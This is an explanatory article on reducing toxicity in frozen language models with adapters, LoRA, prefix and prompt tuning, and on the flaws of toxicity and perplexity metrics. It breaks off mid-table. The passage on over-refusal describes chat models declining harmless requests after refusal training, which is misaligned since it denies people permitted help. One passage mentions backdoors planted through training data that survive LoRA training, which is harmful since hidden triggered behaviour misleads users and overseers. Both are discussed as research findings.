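# Reducing toxicity in language models while most of their weights stay frozen

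## What it means to detoxify a frozen model

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by drawing tokens one after another. Its behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A base model has been trained only to predict text, using a large body of it, and has had no training as an assistant. Base models often produce toxic text, meaning rude, hateful, threatening or sexually abusive language. In practice, text counts as toxic if a chosen classifier scores it that way. Detoxifying a model means making it produce less toxic text.

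One way to detoxify a language model is to continue training it and let every weight change. Another is to freeze the original weights and train a small number of added ones. Methods of the second kind are called parameter-efficient, and researchers developed them mainly to save memory and storage. Published results conflict on whether they also produce a better detoxified model, meaning one that is equally non-toxic but has lost less of its general ability.

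### Why base models produce toxic text

Training teaches a language model to give high probability to the text in its corpus, and some text on the web is abusive. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, to score two web corpora of about 8 million documents each. The classifier rated 4.3% of the documents (roughly 340,000) in WebText, the training data for OpenAI's GPT-2, as toxic, even though OpenAI had already excluded links from a blocklist of offensive Reddit communities. In an open replica of WebText, the figure was 2.1%.

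A few percent is enough to matter. Gehman and colleagues cut about 100,000 web sentences in half, gave the first halves to five models of the time as prompts, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. Depending on the model, 44% to 60% of the harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Some of the prompts that led every model to produce toxic text were toxic themselves. Others were harmless but ended with an opening quotation mark or an unfinished stock phrase such as "full of", where an insult is a fairly likely next word.

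In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (2022), Wang, Ping and colleagues tested five models with between 126 million and 530 billion weights, all trained on the same corpus. They found that the models were nearly equally toxic regardless of size, and concluded that toxicity comes from the training data.

### Where to intervene

A developer can filter the corpus before pretraining. This addresses the cause, but Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to choose the filtering rule in advance, and that each change to the rule means retraining a large model from scratch. Toxicity classifiers also tend to overrate the toxicity of text in African American English and text that merely mentions a minority identity. Gehman and colleagues warn that filtering by classifier could therefore remove such writing from the corpus and leave the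 model worse at handling it.

Changes to decoding, the stage at which the model picks its next token, don't require retraining the model. The simplest, a list of forbidden words, barely helped in Gehman and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, where the share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 48% to 43%. A blocklist cannot catch a contemptuous sentence that contains no swearwords. PPLM, which uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal state at every token, lowered the share to 17%, but the researchers sampled only 10 continuations per prompt for it instead of 25, so it had fewer chances to produce a toxic one. It also took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

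Further training comes between these two stages. It takes far less compute than pretraining and can leave the speed of generation unchanged. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's training on about 150,000 nontoxic documents, which lowered the same share from 48% to 23%. Training on toxic documents instead raised it to 77%. Most of the methods in the later cases use further training. The boundary with decoding methods is not strict, since those can also use a small trained module. *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trains such a module on toxic text and steers the frozen model away from the module's predictions.

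### Toxic continuations and refusals

In all of the experiments above, a model continues a fragment of text, and success means that a classifier detects less abuse in the continuation. Refusal training instead aims to make a chat model decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with a crime, by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals.

Low toxicity and refusal of dangerous requests are separate properties. Perspective API defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment", which doesn't cover polite instructions for making a poison. A model could therefore score very well on toxicity and still comply with every dangerous request. It could also reliably refuse such requests but complete a hateful sentence when someone supplies the first half. The cases that follow include training for each property, and a result for one is only indirect evidence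 about the other.

### Full fine-tuning and why it can cause forgetting

Full fine-tuning on nontoxic text uses the same objective as pretraining and changes only the data. For each document x in the nontoxic corpus, training adjusts all the weights θ to increase

Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ),

the log-probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. The result is a new set of weights θ + Δ, where the change Δ has as many entries as the model has weights.

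This objective does nothing to preserve the model's existing abilities. The nontoxic corpus is a narrow subset of the original. According to Wang and colleagues, the standard recipe keeps only the least toxic 2% of documents. The weights that produce insults also encode grammar, facts and dialects, and training can change them in any way that fits the subset better. The resulting loss of earlier abilities is called forgetting.

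A short calculation shows what governs its size. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, study fine-tuning for mathematics, code and instruction following, but their approximation is general. Let L be the loss on the pretraining text, that is, how badly the model predicts it. For a small change Δ,

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The first-derivative term drops out because pretraining ends close to a minimum, where the slope is about zero. Forgetting therefore depends on how large the change is (doubling Δ quadruples the damage) and on its direction, since a big step along a flat direction costs almost nothing. The formula does not care which method produced Δ. When a parameter-efficient method amounts to a change in the weights, the same rule applies to that change.

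### Four ways to train a frozen model

The models discussed here are Transformers, which turn each token into a vector of d numbers and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which draws information from earlier positions into each position, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position by itself. The vectors computed along the way are called activations. Parameter-efficient methods differ mostly in where in this computation they make changes.

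**Adapters.** Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, insert two small networks into every layer, one after the attention part and one after the feed-forward part. Each takes an activation h and returns

h′ = h + U ψ(D h).

The matrix D projects h from d numbers down to m numbers, where m is the adapter's width and is much smaller than d. The function ψ is a simple nonlinearity, such as one that sets negative values to zero. U then projects the result back up to d numbers, and the residual connection adds the original h. Training starts with D and U near zero, so h′ almost equals h and the model at first behaves as if the adapter were absent. Houlsby and colleagues found that training can fail if h′ starts too far from h. They also retrained the layers' normalization parameters, a small exception to the freeze.

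Removing the adapter restores the original model, because the original weights are intact. The claim that the design has perfect memory of earlier tasks holds only in this sense. The detoxified model runs with the adapter switched on, and nothing guarantees that it still predicts ordinary text as well as the original does.

**LoRA.** Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, works on the weight matrices themselves. It leaves a matrix W frozen and uses in its place

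W′ = W + (α/r) B A.

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16, and it limits how many independent directions the update can change. The constant α sets the strength of the update. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so their product is zero and training begins from the unaltered model. After training, one can merge the product into W, and the model then runs as fast as the original. Adapters, by contrast, slowed GPT-2 by 20% to 30% when Hu and colleagues processed one short input at a time.

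Low rank limits the directions of the update but not its size, so a large α or a high learning rate (the step size of training) can still make BA big. The choice of matrices to update also matters. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, while Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, needed LoRA on every linear layer to match full fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion weights, and found that the rank made no difference. Two experiments that both report using "LoRA" may therefore differ in which matrices they trained and how much they changed them.

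**Prefix tuning.** Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, leave the computation inside the layers alone and give the model something extra to attend to. They place a number of invented positions before the text. For an ordinary position i, the frozen model computes the activation hᵢ from the token and everything to its left. For a position in the prefix, training sets the activation directly:

hᵢ = Pᵢ, for every layer at once,

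where P is a table of trainable numbers. Since each real token can attend to the prefix, P influences everything the model writes. Optimizing P directly proved unstable, so Li and Liang generated it from a smaller table through an auxiliary network, which they discarded after training.

**Prompt tuning** (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021, *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*) simplifies this further by training vectors only at the input. The frozen model converts the text into a matrix X of token vectors, puts the trained vectors S in front, and computes all later activations from the combined matrix [S; X]. S acts like a written instruction, except that its vectors need not correspond to real words.

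Lester and colleagues used T5 models that had learned in pretraining to begin every output with a special marker. They suspected that fine-tuning would easily undo this behavior but that a prompt would not, because it cannot change the weights that produce it. Several of their mid-sized models failed to learn many tasks at all until extra pretraining removed the behavior, though the largest, with 11 billion weights, worked without this step. This limitation bears on detoxification because models also learn toxic continuation in pretraining, although that behavior is much less rigid.

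Two other methods, IA3 and QLoRA, recur in the literature. IA3, from *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022), multiplies certain activations in each layer by learned scaling factors that all start at one. QLoRA, from Dettmers and colleagues, applies LoRA to a quantized model. It stores each frozen weight in 4 bits and trains A and B in 16 bits, which cuts the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model from over 780 gigabytes to under 48.

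### How many numbers each method trains

A 4096 by 4096 weight matrix, a common size in models with several billion weights, has 16,777,216 entries. Full fine-tuning trains all of them. LoRA at rank 8 trains 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 weights, or 0.39% as many.

An adapter of width 256 on activations of the same size has two projections of 256 × 4096 entries each, plus 4096 + 256 bias terms (constants added after each projection). The sum is 2,101,504, or 12.5% of the matrix. This makes adapters look more extravagant than they are, because LoRA needs a separate pair of matrices for every weight matrix it adapts and an adapter serves a whole part of a layer. A fairer comparison takes a complete layer, with four attention matrices of 4096 by 4096 and two feed-forward matrices of 4096 by 16,384:

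| Method | Trained in one layer | Numbers trained | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All six matrices | 201,326,592 | 100% |
| Adapter, width 256 | Two adapters | 4,203,008 | 2.1% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | A and B for all six matrices | 589,824 | 0.29% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | A and B for two attention matrices | 131,072 | 0.07% |
| Prefix tuning, 10 positions | A key and a value vector per position | 81,920 | 0.04% |
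| IA3 | Three scaling vectors | 24,576 | 0.01% |

Prompt tuning trains nothing inside the layers. With 100 input vectors of 4096 numbers, its cost for the entire model is 409,600.

These counts determine how much memory training needs and how much disk space the result takes. They are poor predictors of how much a model's behavior can change or how much it forgets. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), for instance, reports a substantial drop in earlier abilities after ordinary LoRA training.

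### Two hypotheses about frozen weights

If a model detoxified with its weights frozen predicts ordinary text better than one detoxified by full fine-tuning, there are at least two possible reasons, with different practical consequences.

According to the confinement hypothesis, freezing protects a model's ability by restricting how the update can change it. An adapter must pass its correction through m numbers, and LoRA can change a matrix in only r directions. These limits rule out most of the changes that full fine-tuning could make, including many that would do damage. If this is right, a frozen model should keep more of its ability than a fully fine-tuned model with equally low toxicity. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) offers some support from other tasks. Models trained with LoRA usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned models at equal task accuracy,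 though some choices of α and learning rate reversed the result.

The weaker-learning hypothesis holds that freezing weights appears to protect a model's abilities only because the model learns less. The title of an influential 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, mentions both effects. On this view, full fine-tuning with smaller steps or an earlier stop would preserve those abilities just as well. Liu and colleagues report this pattern in experiments where full fine-tuning at a suitable learning rate could beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting.

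The weaker-learning hypothesis matters especially for detoxification, because a model acquires its toxicity in pretraining, along with everything else, and removing it is a kind of forgetting. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. It notes that later LoRA training often leaves the planted behavior in place, while full fine-tuning is more likely to overwrite it. A method that generally preserves old associations may also preserve the toxic ones.

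Both hypotheses can be partly true, in proportions that may vary with the model and the method. To separate them, researchers can bring a partly frozen model and a fully fine-tuned one to the same level of toxicity, then measure which has lost more ability. For a fair comparison, full fine-tuning needs its own well-chosen learning rate and stopping point. Otherwise the frozen method may do better only because full fine-tuning ran for too long.

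## How toxicity and language ability are measured

To compare how much language ability two models have lost once they are brought to equal toxicity, researchers need to measure both. Most detoxification papers measure toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts and ability with perplexity, sometimes adding question-answering tasks. Each of these measures has flaws large enough to matter when two methods differ by only a point or two.

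### The RealToxicityPrompts test

The prompts are the first halves of sentences from the web and average about 12 tokens. Because toxic sentences are rare, Gehman and colleagues drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective API's toxicity scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Of the prompts, 21,744 scored as toxic and 77,272 did not.

The model under test writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. It uses nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step and picks at random from those that together hold 90% of the probability. Perspective API then scores every continuation without its prompt. If sᵢⱼ is the score of continuation j of prompt i, and there are N prompts, the two standard measures are

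expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

toxicity probability = (1/N) Σᵢ [maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5],

where the square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Expected maximum toxicity is the worst score for each prompt, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

Both measures are based on the most toxic of 25 continuations, so they are far higher than the score of a typical continuation. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, ran the multilingual model mGPT on a version of the test in 17 languages. Its toxicity probability was 46.8%, but the average toxicity score of its continuations was 0.121.

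A simple model shows how the two levels relate. Suppose every continuation has the same chance q of being toxic. A prompt counts as harmless only if all 25 continuations are harmless, which happens with probability (1 − q)²⁵, so

toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − q)²⁵.

At q = 3.5% this gives 59%, and at q = 1.9% it gives 38%. Wang and colleagues measured these two toxicity probabilities for their 1.3-billion-weight model before and after training it on nontoxic text it had generated. On this calculation, the drop of 21 points means toxic continuations became a little more than half as common as before. The toxicity probability also depends heavily on the number of continuations per prompt. With 10, the number Gehman and colleagues used for PPLM, a q of 3.5% would give only 30%.

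Prompts differ in how often they lead to toxic text, but the calculation treats them all alike. The same 1.3-billion-weight model produced at least one toxic continuation for 90% of the toxic prompts and 51% of the nontoxic ones. Solving the formula separately for each group gives q values of 8.8% and 2.8%, which average 4.1% over all prompts instead of 3.5%. Prompts also vary within each group, which pushes the true average higher. A toxicity probability therefore gives only a lower limit on how often a model's continuations are toxic.

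Measured toxicity also depends on the mix of prompts. The same model will show much lower toxicity on nontoxic prompts alone than on the full set. Many later papers use a subset to save money, such as the 10,000 prompts in *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025).

### What perplexity measures

Perplexity starts from the log-loss. For a text of N tokens, the average log-loss is

L = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

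and the perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/10 would have a loss of log 10, about 2.30, and a perplexity of 10. That is also the perplexity of a blind guess among ten equally likely tokens. More generally, perplexity is one divided by the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct token. Wang and colleagues' most effective training set raised their 1.3-billion-weight model's perplexity from 10.18 to 11.19, so this typical probability fell from 9.8% to 8.9%.

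Comparing a model with smaller ones helps show whether a loss in language ability is serious, which is hard to tell from such numbers alone. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion weights from scratch on a web corpus, keeping only the 22% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores. It predicted text only about as well as a model trained on the whole corpus with 417 million weights, less than a third as many.

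These figures are all held-out perplexities, which researchers compute on real text that the model has not seen. Many papers instead report generated-text perplexity, which applies the same formula to the detoxified model's continuations, using a second language model's probabilities. This measures how well the second model predicts the continuations, rather than how well the detoxified model predicts what people write.

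A low perplexity on generated text can therefore be a bad sign. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists a perplexity of 25.57 for the output of GPT-2 Large and 12.47 after detoxification with Quark, a reinforcement-learning method. Quark made the output more predictable and somewhat less varied, with the proportion of distinct word pairs falling from 0.87 to 0.80, but it did not double the model's ability. A model that wrote the same stock sentence every time could have an even lower perplexity. Garbled output raises perplexity, and a few extreme values can dominate an average, so Li and colleagues reported medians.

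### Why perplexities from different papers do not compare

The perplexity of generated text depends on which model scores it. *TRACE Back from the Future* uses GPT2-XL, while Li and colleagues use mT5-XL, a multilingual model trained on different data. The two models would give the same sentence different perplexities.

Held-out perplexity depends on the choice of text. The losses that Welbl and colleagues report for their unfiltered model correspond to a perplexity of about 11 on web pages and 18 on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, because the formula divides the total log-loss by the number of tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total log-loss of 600. If one model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their average losses are 2.4 and 3.0, and their perplexities are about 11 and 20.

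*zip2zip* (2025) for this reason calls token-level perplexity unsuitable for comparing tokenizers. A common remedy, set out in *Byte Language Models* (2026), is to divide by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × L / ln 2.

Both models in the example score 0.87. Bits per byte is still an imperfect correction. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) disputes the widespread belief that it is independent of the tokenizer, and *Apples to Apples* (2026) points out that the same content takes more bytes in some scripts than in others.

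None of this affects a comparison of the same model's perplexity on the same text before and after detoxification. The change from the base model is therefore more useful than an absolute perplexity copied from another paper, which is of almost no use.

The change in a model's perplexity after further training contains almost no information about its toxicity. Gehman and colleagues measured a held-out perplexity of 18.04 for GPT-2. Further training on nontoxic documents raised it to 18.57, and training on toxic documents raised it to 18.53. The model trained on toxic documents was far more toxic than the other, yet both predicted web text about equally well. Training on any narrow selection of documents would probably have caused much of the small rise.

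### Banned words and toxic prompts

Some detoxification methods use a blocklist, which sets the probability of certain words to zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single banned word in the validation text makes the average loss and the perplexity infinite. Wang and colleagues report infinite perplexity for their word-banning baseline, although its accuracy on question-answering tasks was the same as the original model's.

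Perplexity can also miss serious damage. Welbl and colleagues consider a filter that discards unwanted outputs after the model has written them. If every text has at least a probability ε of getting through, the filter cannot raise the loss per token by more than

−(1/n) ln ε,

where n is the length of the document in tokens. With ε = 1% and n = 100 the limit is 0.046, a rise in perplexity of less than 5%. Yet the filter could be throwing away 99% of all texts that mention women. A large gap in loss is evidence of harm, but a small one does not rule it out.

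Toxic prompts cause a subtler problem, because a model that is better at turning away from them is likely to have worse generated-text perplexity. Language models tend to continue in the tone of the prompt. *GLaM* (2021) found that the toxicity of continuations from Google's GLaM model closely followed that of the prompts. An ordinary scoring model therefore gives an abusive continuation of an abusive prompt a fairly high probability, and a polite continuation a low one.

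*Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (Kwak, Kim and Hwang, 2022) describes a method that freezes GPT-2 and trains an added block. On toxic prompts, the method cut toxicity probability from 88% to 12%, but the perplexity of the continuations rose from 59 to 160. DExperts, which steers the model with two auxiliary models, reached a perplexity of 96 and a toxicity probability of 32%. In a separate test, 45 human raters judged the text from Kwak and colleagues' method more fluent than that from DExperts, even though its perplexity was higher. The high perplexity still partly reflected real flaws in the text, since Kwak and colleagues acknowledge that their model sometimes writes incoherently to avoid a toxic continuation.

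Held-out perplexity has a milder version of the same fault, because real validation text includes some toxic documents. In Welbl and colleagues' most strictly filtered model, the loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. A detoxified model should assign toxic documents lower probability, so the larger rise is mostly the intended effect. One solution is to measure perplexity only on nontoxic text, which Wang and colleagues did as a check. They found the same pattern of increases as on the full validation set.

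### Tests of knowledge and reasoning

Perplexity averages over every token, and many tokens are easy to predict, such as articles and the ends of long words. A model could therefore lose specific knowledge with little effect on its perplexity. Capability tests measure that knowledge directly. In a zero-shot test, the model answers questions without seeing any worked examples, and researchers count the correct answers.

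Wang and colleagues averaged zero-shot accuracy over nine tasks, including reading comprehension, common-sense questions and predicting the last word of a passage. Their 1.3-billion-weight model scored 54.3% before detoxification and 54.4% after the training that raised its perplexity by 10%. But the average is not very sensitive, so a change of half a point is weak evidence that language ability has changed. Five of the nine tasks offer only two answers, so guessing would score about 37% overall, and the average rose only from 46.7% to 64.6% between the 126-million-weight model and the 530-billion-weight one.

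Accuracy can also fall much more than perplexity suggests. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the accuracy of Welbl and colleagues' most strictly filtered model dropped from 50.1% to 34.9%, although its loss on the least toxic documents rose by only 7%.

MMLU is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. It tests learned facts more directly than the common-sense tasks do, but it can reveal a loss of knowledge only if the model knew the answers before detoxification. Li and colleagues tested BLOOM, a 7-billion-weight model, in four languages before and after detoxification and saw little change in its abilities. However, its MMLU scores were between 27% and 30% throughout, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had hardly any measurable knowledge to lose. Their results on HellaSwag, a common-sense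 test where the model scored between 33% and 51%, are better evidence that it kept its abilities.

Mathematics and code tests require a chain of correct steps, and a grader checks the final answer or runs the program, so small losses in accuracy per step accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step solution 82% of the time, but at 97% per step it succeeds only 54% of the time. These tests can therefore detect damage that a multiple-choice test could miss, provided the model is strong enough to solve the problems.

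Refusal training can lead a chat model to over-refuse, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A test that grades written answers counts these refusals as wrong answers. A model that knows 60% of the answers but refuses one question in five at random will score 48%, as if it had forgotten a fifth of what it knew. Distinguishing refusals from lost knowledge matters because a refusal habit may be much easier to correct.

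Researchers can separate refusals from wrong answers by counting the refusals and reporting accuracy on the remaining questions, though this can mislead if the model refuses mostly hard questions. They can also compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options instead of asking for a written answer, so the model cannot refuse. This distinction matters for a case discussed later, in which MMLU accuracy collapsed after refusal training.

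### How well the toxicity score matches human judgment

Wang and colleagues compared Perspective API scores with human ratings. They took the highest-scoring continuation from each of 19 models on each of 300 prompts and had five people rate it. Across the 19 models, the average human rating and the average Perspective API score had a correlation of 0.966.

That figure comes from averages over hundreds of texts, in which errors on single texts partly cancel, and from models that differed widely in toxicity. Agreement is weaker on single texts. When three members of Gehman and colleagues' team judged 100 texts by GPT-2, they agreed with the classifier on 80% of them, and the correlation was 0.65. The classifier can reliably distinguish models that differ widely in toxicity, but neither study shows that it can detect a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in expected maximum toxicity, the gap between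 adapters and full fine-tuning on Wang and colleagues' 1.3-billion-weight model.

Automatic toxicity scores also become less reliable as models become less toxic. Welbl and colleagues had people rate continuations that scored above 0.75. For strongly detoxified models, the raters judged most of these continuations non-toxic. Many of these false positives contained words for minority identities. Among the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". At that point, lowering the score further may mainly remove harmless text about minorities.

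Gehman and colleagues treat the Perspective API score as a probability because, they say, its developers had calibrated it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the score is uncalibrated, because the developers normalized it on a dataset that was half toxic and half nontoxic, unlike any real body of text. On such a dataset, a score of 0.9 is nine times as common among toxic comments as among nontoxic ones. A continuation with that score is therefore 69% likely to be toxic if 20% of the model's continuations are truly toxic, but only about 16% likely if 2% are. This calculation optimistically assumes that the classifier works as well on model output as on the online comments it was trained on.

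The 20-token limit also causes errors. Welbl and colleagues note that it can cut a harmless word short, leaving a vulgar one, and that it often leaves too little context for a judgment. With longer samples, the classifier's scores tended to match human ratings more closely, although the overall results were similar.

Another problem is that the same classifier is often used both to select the training data and to score the result. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular, because a model that has learned the classifier's mistakes scores better for it. When full fine-tuning and parameter-efficient methods train on the same documents, both benefit. Full fine-tuning may benefit more, because it has the most freedom to fit those documents closely and reproduce the classifier's errors.

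### Unequal costs between social groups

An average can hide a loss that falls mostly on one group of people. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 in several ways and measured its perplexity on different held-out sets of nontoxic tweets. With PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on tweets in White-aligned English (their term for the variety they compared with African American English) and 4.3-fold on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

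Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between African American English and White-aligned English. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English. With GeDi, which uses a second, smaller model to guide the first, the ratio reached almost 400 at the highest detoxification strength.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labeled data behind all these methods. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many truly abusive comments mention the minorities they are aimed at. Training on these labels teaches a model to avoid the dialect and words for minority groups along with the insults. PPLM and GeDi leave the base model's weights unchanged, so freezing the weights evidently does not prevent the problem.

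Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern after filtering the training corpus. Their standard model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but strict filtering raised the loss more on sentences about women. The loss also rose more on African American English than on White-aligned English.

Wang and colleagues found much less inequality when they repeated part of this test. They used BOLD, a collection of Wikipedia sentences about people of different genders and ethnic backgrounds, and compared the 1.3-billion-weight model before and after detoxification:

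| Sentences about | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male actors | 11.6 | 12.7 | 9% |
| Female actors | 11.4 | 12.4 | 9% |
| European Americans | 13.9 | 15.1 | 9% |
| Asian Americans | 13.5 | 14.8 | 10% |
| African Americans | 14.1 | 15.4 | 9% |
| Hispanic Americans | 15.6 | 17.2 | 10% |

The paper describes the rise in perplexity as larger for Hispanic Americans than for the other groups. This is true in absolute terms, but that group started with the highest perplexity, and the proportional rises are almost the same.

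The milder treatment may explain the difference from the earlier findings. Wang and colleagues continued training a finished model on the less toxic half of the text it had generated, whereas Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter removed 78% of the corpus before training began. Wikipedia sentences are also an easy test, because they are about minorities but rarely written in a minority dialect. The table is good evidence that Wang and colleagues' training did not damage one topic much more than another, but it does not show how the training affected African American English.

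### Classifier updates and the end of Perspective API

The developers of Perspective API have retrained it over the years, often without telling users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts prompts in February 2023 and found that the number counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023).

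Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the saved output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. On one toxicity measure, 24 models changed rank, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Rescoring lowered the expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method, from 0.332 to 0.236 within months of its publication. An author who scores a new method today but copies older methods' results from their papers could therefore report a large improvement that comes entirely from changes in the classifier. The researchers recommend that authors publish their models' continuations with the date of scoring, and rescore the continuations of every method they compare.

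Following that advice will soon require a different classifier. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective API, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service's last day will be December 31, 2026, and that it won't directly help users move to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that benchmarks based on the API will become irreproducible, because nobody will be able to check old scores or obtain new ones. They have released Perspective API scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can measure how much a replacement's scores differ on the same texts.

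Researchers cannot use the archive to score a new model's output. For new experiments, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or classifiers with public weights and fixed version numbers. No existing classifier meets all their requirements, and Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and inherits its definition of toxicity. Researchers can still compare a new low-rank method fairly with full fine-tuning if they run both models themselves, or find saved continuations from each, and score all the text with the same version of one classifier.

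## Adapters and prefix tuning on models of up to 530 billion parameters

In 2022, Wang and colleagues compared adapters with full fine-tuning for detoxifying a base model of 530 billion weights, three times the size of GPT-3. Their study is the main evidence that adapters protect a model's abilities during detoxification, and they say nobody had studied detoxification at that scale before. They scored toxicity with versions of Perspective API older than May 2022, so the results are useful mainly for comparing models within the study.

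### Five models and two training sets

The five models have 126 million, 357 million, 1.3 billion, 8.3 billion and 530 billion weights. All have a design like GPT-3's and were trained on the same English corpus, which combined 15 datasets. The largest is a version of Megatron-Turing NLG, with 105 layers and activations of 20,480 numbers. The 1.3-billion-weight model has 24 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers.

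Wang and colleagues detoxified each model with two kinds of text. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), which Gehman and colleagues had used on GPT-2, trains the model on about 150,000 filtered web documents.

SGEAT, or Self-Generation Enabled domain-Adaptive Training, uses the model's own writing instead. The most effective version has four steps:

1. The model writes 100,000 documents without any prompt. Perspective API scores them, and the first halves of the 25,000 least toxic documents become prompts.
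2. The model writes four continuations of each prompt, up to 1,000 tokens long, for a total of 100,000.
3. Perspective API scores the continuations, and the researchers keep the less toxic half, which leaves 50,000 documents.
4. The model continues training on these documents with the ordinary next-token objective.

SGEAT uses a third as many documents as DAPT, and its documents for the 1.3-billion-weight model are slightly more toxic on average (0.03 on Perspective API's scale, against 0.01), but it removed more toxicity at every model size. Wang and colleagues offer two reasons. First, the generated text is close to what the model already tends to write, so training on it acts directly on the continuations that the model is likely to produce. The 1.3-billion-weight model had a perplexity of 5.98 on the generated text and 7.93 on the filtered web text. Second, training on generated text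 reduces the mismatch between ordinary training, where a model always predicts the next token of a human text, and use, where it has to continue its own.

Clean training data is not enough. When the researchers generated a training set from the single least toxic prompt, its average toxicity score was only 0.0004, but training on it lowered the model's toxicity probability only from 59% to 52%. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the data. Training on comments that human annotators had labeled nontoxic raised the probability to 61%, and training on text generated from a prompt that introduced it as containing no rude language raised it to 62%.

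### Larger models were harder to detoxify

Differences in perplexity are hard to compare across model sizes, because a rise of 1 is a much larger change for a model that starts at 6 than for one that starts at 18. Log-loss avoids this problem. The rise in log-loss is the logarithm of the perplexity after training divided by the perplexity before, so DAPT's effect on the largest model was

ln(7.32 / 6.27) = 0.155.

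The table gives results after three epochs (passes through the training documents) of full fine-tuning. The log-loss columns are calculated from the published perplexities.

| Model | Toxicity probability, base | After DAPT | After SGEAT | Rise in log-loss, DAPT | Rise in log-loss, SGEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% | 0.012 | 0.096 |
| 357 million | 58% | 43% | 36% | 0.011 | 0.088 |
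| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% | 0.021 | 0.095 |
| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% | 38% | 0.033 | 0.125 |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% | 0.155 | 0.226 |

Training on either dataset reduced toxicity least in the largest model and damaged that model most. DAPT raised its log-loss almost five times as much as it raised the 8.3-billion-weight model's. SGEAT raised its perplexity from 6.27 to 7.86, the same as the original 8.3-billion-weight model's. By that measure, detoxification cancelled the benefit of having 64 times as many weights. The damage appears smaller on the nine zero-shot tasks, where the detoxified 530-billion-weight model averaged 62.6% and the original 8.3-billion-weight model 60.0%.

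Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models need more data and more epochs to lose their toxicity. They set the learning rate to 0.00001 for the largest model and 0.00002 for the others. The smaller steps could also explain why the largest model stayed more toxic, but they make its larger loss of ability more surprising.

### Adapters and prefix tuning on the 1.3-billion-weight model

Before using parameter-efficient methods on the large models, the researchers tested several settings on the 1.3-billion-weight model with the DAPT documents. They trained the added weights for more epochs than in full fine-tuning, until perplexity reached a similar level. The results therefore differ mainly in how much toxicity remained.

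| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Held-out perplexity |
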